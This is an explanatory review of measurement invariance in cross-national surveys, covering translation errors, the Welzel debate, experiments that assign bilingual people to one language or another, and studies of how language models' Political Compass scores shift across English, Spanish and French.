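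Comparisons within a country are easier to defend for the same reason. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) places people from several survey programmes on common scales, assuming that each item works the same way in every country. It treats the gap between a country's graduates and its school-leavers as the safest result, because both groups answered the same questionnaire. For social liberalism, it recommends using the country scores only to rank countries. A ranking requires weaker assumptions, but it can still be wrong when the distance between two countries is smaller than the difference in their intercepts.

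### Attitudes to AI

The few invariance tests of attitudes to AI so far have given similar results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tested a scale of support for military uses of AI in nine countries. Making the loadings equal across countries lowered the CFI by only 0.002, but making the intercepts equal as well lowered it by another 0.015, which is beyond the usual limit. Researchers can therefore compare across countries how closely people's general view of AI is related to their support for its military use, but they should be cautious about ranking the countries by their average support.

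Large studies can pass other checks without testing invariance. *Conditional Values* (2026) relates people's evaluations of AI to their other attitudes in 24 country samples. Repeating the analysis with only the 170 of 192 components that had enough answers in every country gave results that correlated with the original ones at 0.994. Leaving out the eight samples whose fieldwork began in 2025 gave a correlation of 0.935. Missing answers are therefore unlikely to drive the results, and the effect of the timing seems modest. Neither check tests whether a question about AI means the same in two languages, and according to the paper they "do not establish language invariance".

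### Shifts that every item shares

In the four-item example, the test could detect the faulty item because the other three were sound. Suppose instead that the translator in Country 2 chose a milder phrase for the top of the answer scale, and this raised the average on all four items by 1.2 points. All the gaps are now equal, as they would be if people in Country 2 were 0.8 units more trusting. The model with equal intercepts fits perfectly, and the researcher concludes that the scale is comparable and that the countries differ in trust. The supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* lists translation, interview mode, sampling and response rates among the factors that can affect all of a country's answers in this way.

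The 2001 Vietnamese questionnaire came close to this case, because the same mistake raised reported approval of a strong leader, rule by experts and army rule. A researcher who combined the three items into a scale would have seen what looked like strong public support for all three, and no item would have stood out.

Other results from the same survey can sometimes indicate a shift shared across questions. Spaniards rated power and achievement higher than Danes did, but they also rated universalism and benevolence higher, by 0.12 points. Schwartz's theory treats these pairs as opposed, since the first is about self-interest and the second about concern for others. A Spanish habit of choosing higher answers could explain only part of this pattern, because Danes scored higher on hedonism and self-direction, and a uniform shift would have raised Spanish scores on those too.

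A scale may also pass every test while people in two countries understand it differently, as long as its items are related to each other in the same way in both countries. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* distinguishes statistical equivalence from shared understanding, and recommends cognitive interviews to check whether people understand the items the same way.

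None of these methods works for an item that stands alone, such as the WVS question on whether most people can be trusted. Researchers could add more items on general trust to future waves and test them together, but this would not show whether the answers they already have are comparable.

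## Does failing an invariance test make a comparison invalid?

Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values failed the invariance tests, yet its country averages correlate strongly with facts from outside the survey, such as national wealth. Welzel blames the tests, and in *Non-invariance?* (2023, first published in 2021) he, Brunkert and colleagues argue that a failed test does not settle whether people in different countries understood the items differently. Among those who disagree are Eldad Davidov, who tested the European Social Survey's values scale, and Bengt Muthén, who helped to develop the alignment method.

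### Answers near the end of the scale

If nearly everyone in a country answers near the top or bottom of the range an item allows, their answers can't differ much, which limits how strongly two items can correlate. Welzel argues in *Measurement Equivalence?* that a scale will therefore look less coherent in countries whose averages are extreme, regardless of how people there understand the items.

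The effect is clearest in yes/no answers. Their variance, a measure of how much answers differ from person to person, is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who say yes. The variance is 0.25 when 50% say yes and 0.0475 when 95% do.

Suppose that people in two countries read two statements about the same value in the same way. Each person leans towards or away from each statement and agrees with it if the leaning is above a line that is the same in both countries. The leanings follow a bell curve, and the correlation between a person's two leanings is 0.5 in both countries. The only difference is that people in Country 2 hold the value more strongly, so 95% of them agree with each statement, compared with 50% in Country 1. On average, 1,000 people in each country would answer as follows.

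| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both statements | 333 | 912 |
| Yes to only one | 334 | 76 |
| No to both | 333 | 12 |
| Variance of each answer | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Correlation between the two answers | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The correlation drops by about two fifths even though people in both countries understand the statements the same way. If all the correlations in a scale shrank in proportion, the test could still pass, because the model would treat the drop as a sign that people in Country 2 differ less from one another. The test can fail when some items reach the ceiling before others. For example, 95% of people in Country 1 might already accept a milder third statement. The difference in values that raises agreement with the first two statements from 50% to 95% would then raise agreement with this one from 95% to almost 100%. A standard factor model can't easily explain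 gaps of 45 points and about 5 points by a single difference in values, so the milder statement may look mistranslated.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel and his co-authors ignore factor models designed for ordered answer categories. These models estimate both the leanings behind the answers and the lines that separate one answer from the next. Such a model, applied to the table, would recover a correlation of 0.5 in both countries.

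This is a good answer in principle, but the model works only if enough people disagree with the majority. In Country 2 the estimate depends heavily on the 12 people who said no to both statements. If that number had been 8 or 16 by chance, the estimated correlation would have been about 0.34 or 0.61, respectively. When almost everyone gives the same answer, even a large national sample contains little information about how the items are related.

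Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The Mismeasure of Culture*, found a similar pattern in real data. They reanalysed answers from 30 countries, mostly from students, to eight statements about whether society is fair and its political system works. Answers varied least in countries such as Serbia, Lebanon and Greece, where people clearly rejected the statements. The invariance models fitted badly there, even though the researchers used an estimation method common for ordered answers. Only the six countries with the most varied answers reached acceptable scalar invariance: the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Denmark, the United States, Italy and Russia.

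Kusano and colleagues attribute the better fit to the greater variation. But three of those six countries are English-speaking, and the scale was developed for Americans. Shared wording could explain part of the result, and the analysis doesn't separate its effect from that of variation.

### Indexes that add up different things

The factor model is reflective, which means it treats the value as the common cause of the answers. If trust in institutions makes people trust both the courts and the police, answers about the two should correlate. A formative measure is instead the sum of its parts. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the example of alcohol consumption. A researcher can add up the units people drink in beer, wine and spirits without expecting beer drinkers to drink wine as well.

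Welzel and his co-authors argue that values work in this second way. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, calls the principle "compositional substitutability". Two countries can get the same overall score from very different answers, and he regards the scores as equivalent if they go together with the same outcomes. For example, a country that scores 0.8 on tolerance and 0.2 on valuing independence in children has the same average, 0.5, as a country with the reverse scores.

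Welzel was answering Maksim Rudnev, who had asked in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* what such a 0.5 means. Rudnev points out that it could stand for tolerance, independence or a moderate level of both, and he doubts that valuing independence can make up for intolerance. He also calls the formative approach authoritarian, because a researcher can declare that a concept exists without testing it against data. Welzel replied that by this reasoning medicine could not define health.

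Welzel is right that researchers may define an index as they like, but defining it doesn't make its parts comparable across countries. A total of the glasses of alcohol people drink is useful only if a "glass" is about the same size in every country. Similarly, a mistranslated item adds its error to the index whether the index is formative or reflective.

A formative index also makes a mistranslation harder to notice, because its items don't have to agree with one another and a mistranslated one won't stand out. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, notes that the conventional tests of model quality don't work for such measures. Meuleman and colleagues object that the case for treating values as formative lacks sufficient theoretical support and doesn't address this disadvantage. Rudnev also found an inconsistency, since Welzel had earlier defended the index by showing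 that its items had roughly similar loadings in ten cultural zones, an argument that makes sense only if the items are supposed to correlate.

### Correlations with wealth and government

Welzel judges an index by whether it is related to other variables as theory predicts (nomological validity), rather than by whether its items agree with each other. Using emancipative values as their example, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) argue in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that an index's country averages can be strongly related to other variables even when its items don't converge at all among individuals. Welzel's explanation is that random error is large in one person's answers but cancels out in an average of many people.

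Translation errors do not cancel out because, as Bratt points out, averaging does not remove errors that affect a whole group in the same way. Interviewing more people in Vietnam in 2001 would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong thing.

Meuleman and colleagues add that correlations with outside measures can't replace a test of comparability, because anyone who calculates them has already assumed that the scores are comparable. For example, a researcher who plots countries' scores against their wealth has already treated all the scores as being on one scale.

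A strong correlation can also easily hide a single bad translation. Suppose an index correlates at 0.80 with wealth across 50 countries. One country is average on both, but a flawed translation raises its score by one standard deviation. The correlation falls only to 0.79, while the country rises from the middle of the ranking to about ninth place. If flawed translations tended to lower scores in poor countries, they would strengthen the correlation. In Inglehart and Welzel's work on democracy, the Vietnamese error created a correlation in much this way.

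Rudnev also raises the problem of circular reasoning. If researchers accept an index because it correlates with national income, they can't then use the same correlation as evidence that values and income are related.

Kusano and colleagues reduce this risk by stating in advance what their scale should correlate with. They expected people to see their society as fairer where social mobility, well-being and the quality of government were higher. The simple country averages correlated at 0.60 with an index of government quality. The alignment method shrank the differences between countries to a fifth of their size, and the adjusted scores were less strongly related to social mobility and government quality. The researchers concluded that the adjustment had removed real differences.

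That may be true on the whole, but it doesn't show that any particular country's score is accurate. India had high scores despite doing poorly on the outside measures, and the researchers suggest future research into why Indians hold such beliefs. The high scores could also come from a habit of agreeing with whatever the survey says. That would make India's scores too high on only six of the eight statements, because the other two are worded the other way round, for example "Our society is getting worse every year". Leaving India out made little difference to the correlations for those two, which suggests that its answers to them were not unusual. The researchers adjusted for the samples' average age and share of women, but not for language or response style.

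### The rejoinder and a test on European data

In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) answered Meuleman and colleagues and a second group of critics. They restated, with a mathematical proof and an example, that different country averages on a closed scale are enough to make the standard test fail. They criticized the test "especially in its mainstream version", which leaves open the possibility that models of ordered categories do better. The proof shows that the test can fail without any difference in understanding, but not that this happened with a particular item in a particular country.

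They also defended the index again on the grounds that it explains and predicts other variables. This doesn't answer the objection that such correlations presuppose comparable scores. But according to Bratt, Meuleman and colleagues rejected simple averages of items on the basis of research on individuals' scores, and did not address the argument that averaging over a whole country removes much of the error.

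Bratt tested that argument with 546,954 ESS respondents in 39 countries, who answered three items on trust in other people and three on trust in political institutions. He compared each country's simple average with its score from the alignment method. Within each survey round, the two sets of country scores correlated at 0.994 to 0.999 for social trust and at 0.983 to 0.998 for political trust. But the simple averages made the differences between countries look more certain than the aligned scores did.

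Aligned scores and simple averages do not always agree so well. Kusano and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.44 between the two sets of country scores, and Bratt found one of 0.79 when he followed political trust in Belgium over time. Even near-perfect agreement is weaker evidence of comparability than it looks, because a translation that shifts every item in a country would shift both scores.

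Bratt's data include an example of such a shift. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the tenth round of the ESS let people fill in the questionnaire themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered in the next round, but there was no such drop in the countries that kept interviewers. The new method had evidently changed the answers, but the alignment test did not detect this. In the 23 countries that took part in rounds nine to eleven, it flagged 6.9% of the loadings and intercepts for social trust in the tenth round, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. The share for political trust was also lowest in the tenth round.

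Bratt's result contradicts some supporters of invariance testing, who have written that it guarantees comparable measures. His example concerns the way people were questioned, but a mistranslated answer scale could pass the test just as easily.

### Choosing which items count

The psychometricians Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke argue that invariance is not a precondition for comparing groups. In their view, the average difference between groups can be meaningful even when the difference varies from item to item, just as a drug can have an average effect although it helps some patients more than others.

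In the civil service example from the previous section, a researcher who lets the odd item vary will report no difference in trust, while one who averages all four items will report a difference of 0.3 points. Robitzsch and Lüdtke see no statistical reason to prefer either answer. Once the items behave differently, there are more unknown quantities than the data can determine, so each method relies on its own assumption about how the deviations are distributed.

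In the invented example the translation was wrong, so leaving the item out was correct. But if people in Country 2 really did trust their officials more, leaving it out would remove part of what the scale is meant to measure. Dropping items is also a problem when there are many countries, because Poland and Germany might be compared on one set of items and Poland and Austria on another.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke say that researchers must still ensure that translated items are equivalent across languages, a difficult task that no statistical test can do for them. They see invariance tests as a useful way to find items that deserve a closer look.

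Other critics worry about how strict standards affect research. Bratt cites David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner, who wrote in 2024 that the "prohibitionist tone" of the debate was discouraging. They fear that researchers who collect data in several countries will be at a disadvantage compared with those who survey only their own campus. This is a good reason not to discard data after a failed test, but it doesn't affect whether a particular ranking of countries is right.

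A failed test of a translated value question is most useful for showing researchers where to look for the cause. If a country's average is close to the end of the scale, they can refit the data with a model for ordered categories. They can also check whether the item fails between countries that used the same wording. If it does, translation is an unlikely cause. A translation error is much more likely if the item works differently in every country using one language version but normally elsewhere.

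Even then, the two sides may disagree about what the answers measure. Kusano and colleagues describe a dispute over the WVS item on accepting homosexuality, which an overwhelming majority of Libyan respondents reject. Ronald Fischer and others regard these answers as biased because same-sex relationships are a crime in Libya and people may be unwilling to approve of them in public. Welzel and his co-authors regard the law as part of the culture the item is meant to capture. Checking the Arabic wording could rule out a mistranslation, but it would not show how many Libyans privately disagree with the answer they gave.

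## Do bilingual people answer differently in their two languages?

Analyses of existing survey answers can't show how a Libyan or a Spaniard would have answered in another language. Experiments that randomly assign bilingual people to one language version of a questionnaire come closer. Both groups come from the same population, so population differences can't explain a gap between their average answers.

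Even when bilingual people are randomly assigned a language, those who get the Spanish version are also responding to the particular words one translator chose. An experiment with a single translation therefore measures the combined effect of the language and the translator's wording.

### Latino respondents in the United States

The older evidence comes from surveys in which people chose their language. In *Language-of-Interview Effects and Latino Mass Opinion* (2001), the political scientist Taeku Lee compared Spanish and English interviews from a 1989–90 national survey of Latinos and found that the answers differed, sometimes markedly. Lee considered whether the two groups differed in other ways, whether the questions measured attitudes less accurately in one language, and whether people were giving answers they thought would be acceptable, but none of these fully explained the gaps.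 He suggested that each language brings out its own meanings and experiences of being Latino in the United States. In 2014 Lee and Efrén Pérez reported that Latinos interviewed in English knew more about American politics and had stronger views on it, even after adjusting for other characteristics.

Such adjustments cover only what a survey records. In the Latino National Survey of 2006, people who began in English were far more likely to be American-born or naturalised than those who began in Spanish, and they had more education. People who match on all of these may still have different friends and watch different news. About one respondent in six also switched languages during the interview, so people did not always answer a given question in their recorded language.

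Pérez then removed the choice by assigning the language at random in two surveys of bilingual Latino adults. As Pérez, Jessica Lee and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Unexpected, but consistent and pre-registered*, people assigned to English identified more strongly as American and as Latino, but less strongly as Mexican, Cuban or Puerto Rican. Latino identity may be stronger in English because people learn the category "Latino" in the United States, while they learn mostly in Spanish what it means to be Mexican. People assigned to English also refused fewer questions about American politics. Party allegiance and feelings about Barack Obama did not show this pattern.

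### Spanish interviews and COVID-19

The 2023 experiment tested two rival explanations for such gaps. One is that using a language makes it easier to recall information learned in it. The other is that it activates the norms of the associated culture. Researchers often describe Spanish-speaking cultures as collectivist, putting the community before the individual, so Pérez and colleagues preregistered the prediction that Spanish interviews would raise support for public health measures.

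The participants were 1,645 Latino adults, recruited online, who rated themselves very or completely fluent in both languages. They rated four proposals from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"): a mask mandate, half-capacity limits for restaurants and stadiums, proof of vaccination in public places, and a week's quarantine for infected travellers. They then read a message, attributed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, urging them to comply either for their own health or for their communities' health, and rated the proposals again.

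Interviewing people in Spanish lowered their support. The support index was rescaled to run from 0 to 100 and averaged about 60. People who read the individual message in Spanish scored 6.3 points lower than those who read it in English, and people who read the community message in Spanish scored 5.2 points lower than that same English group. These gaps are about a fifth of a standard deviation, or 0.3 to 0.4 points on the original seven-point scale. In English, which message people read made no difference.

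The result fits the idea that people draw on whatever they learned in the language of the interview. Between January 2020 and June 2022, three English-language television networks each broadcast an average of 754 stories about COVID-19 on their nightly news, compared with about 475 for two Spanish-language networks. Misinformation also circulated widely in Spanish on social media. Pérez and colleagues caution that this explanation was their null hypothesis, so they accepted it only because their data didn't support the alternatives. They add that people may have been tired of the subject two years into the pandemic.

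According to the article's introduction, participants gave their first ratings before the researchers assigned them a language, but according to the methods section, the assignment came first. The order affects how to read the result. When the researchers adjusted for the first ratings, the gap for the community message shrank from 5.2 points to 1.6, which implies that the Spanish group was already about 4 points lower at that stage. That early difference was an effect of language if people gave the ratings in their assigned language, but if they gave them beforehand, most of the gap existed before the language could have had any influence. The methods section describes the steps in more detail and is probably right. Even so, each proposal had only one Spanish version, and a slightly harsher phrase for "requirement" could have produced part of the gap.

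### Estonian and Russian

Many people in Estonia speak both Estonian and Russian. Estonian has one pronoun for "he" and "she" and no grammatical gender, while Russian marks gender on nouns and even on past-tense verbs. In *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality*, Pérez and Tavits randomly assigned 1,200 bilinguals to be interviewed in Estonian or Russian. Those interviewed in Estonian held more liberal views on gender equality. Gross (2023), reviewing the two researchers' book *Voicing Politics*, describes the differences as small but statistically distinguishable. People interviewed in Russian were slightly more likely, for instance, to accept that women are more emotional and men more rational. A second experiment, with 262 people, mostly repeated the result. The effect weakened when respondents were told how popular or unpopular measures against gender inequality were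 with the public.

Pérez and Tavits (2017) used the same pair of languages to test whether language affects how close the future feels. Estonian speakers can talk about tomorrow in the present tense, whereas Russian requires a separate future tense. They expected the future to feel closer in Estonian, and people interviewed in Estonian were more willing to support a "green" tax on petrol. In *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, they conclude that the language some people think in will make it harder for them to accept short-term costs for long-term gains.

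Russian is also a minority language in Estonia. *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions* (Pérez and Tavits 2018) describes two further experiments in which bilinguals assigned to a minority language ranked ethnic relations as a more important issue and were more likely to identify the anti-minority party correctly.

These results have plausible but competing explanations. Switching from Estonian to Russian changes the grammar of gender and time, the social standing of the language and the translator's wording all at once. Russian might also remind people of Russian television, which could affect their views on women independently of grammar.

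Experiments elsewhere separate some of these causes. Swedish added a gender-neutral pronoun, *hen*, to its words for "he" and "she". In *Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality*, Tavits and Pérez (2019) ran three experiments that varied the pronouns Swedes used while keeping the language and country the same. Using gender-neutral pronouns made men less prominent in people's minds and shifted their views in a liberal direction. This shows that a single word can affect attitudes, but not that a whole grammar does. In *Linguistic Origins of Gender Equality and Women's Rights*, Liu, Shair-Rosenfield and colleagues studied Romanian–Hungarian bilinguals in Transylvania, and they present their experiment as causal evidence that languages which mark gender encourage unequal attitudes. Hungarian, which has no grammatical gender, is the minority's language there, whereas in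 Estonia the majority speaks the genderless language. If the effect runs the same way in both places, minority status is unlikely to be the cause.

The idea that a language's grammar affects how its speakers value the future is more contested. In *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior*, an experiment with bilinguals in 12 language pairs, participants tended to value future events less in the language that marks the future more distinctly. With so many pairs, a single poor translation is unlikely to explain the result. However, *Low-certainty modals not future tenses cause increased psychological discounting in English* attributes the effect in English to words that express uncertainty, such as "may" and "might". People who talk about a future reward as uncertain may value it less, whatever the tense of the verb.

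### Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

People can also answer differently because a language is foreign to them, whichever language it is. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) used a dilemma in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man from a footbridge into its path. The utilitarian choice, the one that saves the most lives, is to push him.

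In the first experiment, 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel read the dilemma in either their native language or one they had learned later. Overall, 20% would push the man when they read it in their native language, and 33% when they read it in the foreign one. The second experiment had 725 participants, some native English speakers who had learned Spanish and the others native Spanish speakers who had learned English. The table shows how many of them would push the man.

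| | Native English speakers | Native Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | 18% | 47% |
| Dilemma in Spanish | 40% | 19% |

Comparing two groups makes it possible to test whether the wording or the culture explains the result, which an experiment with one group of bilinguals cannot do. If the Spanish text had made pushing sound gentler, native Spanish speakers should have been readier to push than native English speakers. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers in their own languages, and both were readier to push in the foreign one. Spanish culture can't explain this either, since it would have to make native English speakers readier to push and native Spanish speakers less ready.

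Costa and colleagues argue that a foreign language provokes weaker emotions, which makes pushing the man less repellent. As a check, they also tested a less upsetting version in which people divert the train with a switch, and about 80% chose to do so in either language. If the foreign text had confused people, they would have answered more at random, which would have pulled the foreign-language figure towards 50%.

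The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. In the second experiment, every student in a classroom read the dilemmas in the same language. Because classmates tend to resemble one another, the 725 students provide less evidence than 725 people assigned separately would. The overall gap of 26 points (18% versus 44%) is roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

Later work found a much smaller effect. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which the effect appeared only in dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim. Even there, it was below the conventional benchmark for a small effect, usually 0.2 standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 would raise the share willing to push the man from 18% to about 24%. For the switch version, *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015) reports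 three studies with a pooled effect of 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.29). The footbridge effect therefore seems to be real but far smaller on average than the original experiments suggested.

### Two languages from childhood

Most foreign-language experiments compare a language learned at home with one learned at school. Latino respondents who grew up with both Spanish and English are in a different position. But the same sample can also include people who moved to the United States as adults, who may be fluent in English and still react less emotionally in it.

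Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues (2024), in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, studied Venetian, a regional language that many people in north-eastern Italy learn in infancy and speak with family and friends. Earlier work had found that Venetian, like a foreign language, made people more willing to push the man. To find out why, the researchers used ten pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a police officer considers torturing a prisoner to find hidden bombs, which will injure people in one version but only release paint in the other.

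Someone who cares only about consequences will accept torture in the serious case and reject it in the trivial one, while someone who follows a rule against harm will reject it in both. Suppose a person rejects the harmful act in 80% of the trivial cases and 50% of the serious ones. Under this method, her score for concern about consequences is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and her score for adherence to the rule is 0.50 ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.71.

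Participants followed the rule less in Venetian than in Italian, and a second group of Italians followed it less in English than in Italian. Since Venetian stirs emotions as strongly as Italian does, weaker emotion can't be the whole explanation. Peressotti and colleagues propose that people learn moral rules at school, in church and from the media, where Italians don't use Venetian or English much. But the effect was stronger among less proficient speakers of Venetian and English, so fluency also seems to matter. A dilemma about torture may simply sound strange in a language people use mainly at home.

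### Explaining the effects

Ease of recall has the widest support of the proposed mechanisms. It accounts for the identity results in the United States, the attention to ethnic divisions in Estonia and, if Peressotti and colleagues are right, the moral judgments in Venetian. It also explains why party allegiance did not vary with language, since a settled loyalty should come to mind in either language. Its weakness is that researchers can usually find something people learned in one language to fit a result, unless they make the prediction first.

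The explanation based on cultural norms is weaker. It predicted the wrong direction in the COVID-19 experiment and can't account for the crossed results in the footbridge dilemma. Pérez and colleagues still think norms may matter for other subjects.

An interviewer might also affect the answers, for example if a respondent assumes that someone speaking Russian is Russian and avoids giving offence. This may contribute to gaps in spoken interviews, but gaps can also occur without an interviewer, since the COVID-19 gap appeared in an online questionnaire. Another explanation, weaker emotion, applies to languages that people learned late and use little. Pérez found that anxiety, anger and pride during the interview did not account for most of the differences between Spanish and English.

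### Which answer is the real one

In the experiment by Costa and colleagues, 60% of people using a foreign language solved at least one of three reasoning problems, compared with 47% of those using their native language. The foreign-language group's moral judgments could therefore be described as more considered just as reasonably as distorted, so the native-language answers are not necessarily the more sincere ones.

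For many political questions, a bilingual person may have no single true answer. Pérez and colleagues rely on a theory, developed by the political scientist John Zaller and others, that most people have no ready-made opinions on public affairs and form them from whatever comes to mind. On that view, answering in each language draws on a different part of what a person believes, and both answers are genuine unless a mistranslation made one of them a reply to a different question. A survey meant to predict behaviour should then prefer the language in which people deal with the subject. Someone who discusses vaccination with her family in Spanish will probably act on the considerations that occur to her in Spanish.

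### Bilinguals and monolinguals

The experiments above measure language effects in bilingual people, while most cross-national surveys compare people who answer in the main language of their country. The footbridge dilemma results show that effects in the first group can be misleading about differences in the second. A researcher who tested only the Spanish students would conclude that the English version makes people 28 points more willing to push the man, but native speakers of the two languages, each reading the version in their own language, differed by one point.

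People's reactions to a language also depend on its status where they live. Russian is a minority language in Estonia but not in Moscow, so it may remind people in Estonia of ethnic divisions. An effect measured on bilinguals in Estonia may therefore not apply to people in Russia who speak only Russian.

Bilinguals may also miss translation errors that would mislead other respondents, because someone who knows English can often guess what a stiff or slightly wrong translation was supposed to mean. An experiment on bilinguals can therefore find no gap between two versions of a questionnaire even though a translation error distorts the national survey. Any project that uses bilinguals to link two versions runs this risk.

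## Do models answer differently because of the language or because of the translation?

Unlike a bilingual person, a language model can take the same questionnaire in two languages without remembering its first answers, because researchers can ask each question in a new conversation. They can also repeat the test as often as they like. But the translator's wording still changes along with the language, as it does in experiments on bilingual people.

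Much of this research uses the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. One statement is that economic globalisation should serve humanity rather than multinational companies. Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their answers produce two scores between −10 and +10. The economic score runs from left to right and is based on 18 statements, and the social score runs from libertarian to authoritarian and is based on 43.

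### One questionnaire in English, Spanish and French

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the questionnaire. They submitted each statement separately and ran the whole questionnaire four times in each language, with a setting that lets answers vary between runs. This variation shows how large a gap between languages could arise by chance. The table gives the average economic positions.

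| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

All five models are on the left in every language, and only GPT-3.5 in French falls outside the libertarian half of the social scale. The models' positions are therefore roughly the same in all three languages, but their ranking changes. On the economic axis, four of the ten pairs of models change order between English and Spanish, and four between English and French. On the social axis, four pairs change order between English and Spanish, and five between English and French.

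The differences are smaller than these counts suggest. All four economic reversals in Spanish come from Mistral Large, which is the least left-wing model in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. It moved only 1.7 units, but the other four models lie within about 0.6 units of one another in English. On the English social axis, GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.06 units apart, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues warn that the order of models this close may change from one run to the next.

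The choice of language matters more for comparisons between generations of a model. In English, OpenAI's three models have practically the same economic position, so an auditor would conclude that it had not changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2. In French, their positions range from −0.87 to −7.43, and the auditor would report a sharp shift to the left.

The models also moved in different directions. In Spanish, GPT-3.5 was 2.1 units to the right of its English position and Mistral Large was 1.7 units to the left of its own, although both were given the same Spanish text. If a translator had made a statement sound milder, most models would probably have moved the same way. Mistranslation alone therefore can't easily explain the pattern, though models might respond differently to the same error.

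### A second translation

To test the official translations, the researchers used DeepL, a machine translation system, to retranslate the English questionnaire into Spanish and French. The new Spanish text differed from the official one in 55 of the 62 statements. If particular words in the official versions caused the shifts, the shifts should have changed or disappeared with the new translations.

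The researchers also checked whether each shift depended on just a few statements. They drew random sets of statements from each axis, with some statements repeated and others left out, and recalculated the shift 10,000 times. A shift is robust here if the middle 90% of the results lie on the same side of zero. Across five models, two axes and three pairs of languages, 13 of the 30 shifts were robust with the official versions. With the machine translations, 12 of the 13 kept their direction and remained robust. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, which fell from 1.72 to 1.19 units and was no longer robust. Three of the four reversals it had caused still occurred with the machine translation.

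The shifts also correlated strongly between the two sets of translations, at about 0.94 or more for every axis and pair of languages. These correlations overstate the agreement, because each is based on only five points, one per model, and GPT-3.5 lies far from the rest. Without GPT-3.5, the correlation of 0.94 for the economic shift between English and Spanish falls to about 0.79. Both sets of shifts are also measured from the same English answers, so anything unusual in those answers raises the correlation.

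Machine and human translators can both change a statement's meaning, so the researchers compared all 62 statements in English and official Spanish before looking at any answers. They flagged ten whose meaning had changed. These ten, 16% of the questionnaire, produced 17% of the movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, little more than their share. Leaving them out did not change the direction of any robust shift between English and Spanish, though it may have changed the size. Some doubt remains because five statements produced 57% of the economic movement, and some of those differed in substance between the two languages.

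### Rewording the English as well

In another check, the researchers used DeepL to translate each official version into German and back, which changed the wording of 53 of the English statements, 57 of the Spanish and 59 of the French. The table shows how far each model's economic position in Spanish lay to the right (+) or left (−) of its position in English.

| Model | Official Spanish | Machine-translated Spanish | Both languages reworded |
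|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right, and the other four models were now all further left in Spanish. Much of this change probably comes from the new English wording, which moved four of the five models 0.9 to 2.5 units to the right of their original English positions. Switching from English to official Spanish had moved the models by only 0.8 units on average. The researchers don't attribute the English change to wording alone, because they collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions. Translating a statement into German and back can also change its meaning.

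The French results were more stable. GPT-3.5 was still further right in French than in English, by 2.6 units compared with 4.8 in the official versions. GPT-5.2 was further left in French, by 3.1 units compared with 1.7 in the official versions.

None of these checks can isolate the effect of the language. A question in Spanish has to use particular Spanish words, so changing the language always changes the wording too. To estimate the effect of Spanish itself, researchers would need to average over many independent translations and many versions of the English. Even averaging would not remove differences that every translation shares, such as those between "corruption" and the Korean *pup'ae*.

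Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different test, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. The models' positions again depended on the language, but the pattern changed. GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right in Spanish, while Qwen-2.5, which had barely moved on the Political Compass, moved to the left. The researchers conclude that a score describes a model in a given language on a given test and is not evidence of different beliefs in different languages.

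### Why other studies disagree

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the political compass*, tested models in the official languages of the 50 most populous countries and found that language strongly influences the ideology a model displays. They also assigned the models different nationalities. According to a summary by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, a model's positions varied about two and a half times as widely across languages as across nationalities. But the questionnaires were machine-translated, so translation errors may account for some of the variation across languages.

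Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, 2025) gave the official Political Compass in 14 languages to seven models that anyone can download. They tried 11 wordings of the instruction that accompanies each statement, such as "State your opinion on the following proposition", but didn't vary the statement itself. This shows whether a result depends on the instruction, but not whether it depends on how the statement was translated.

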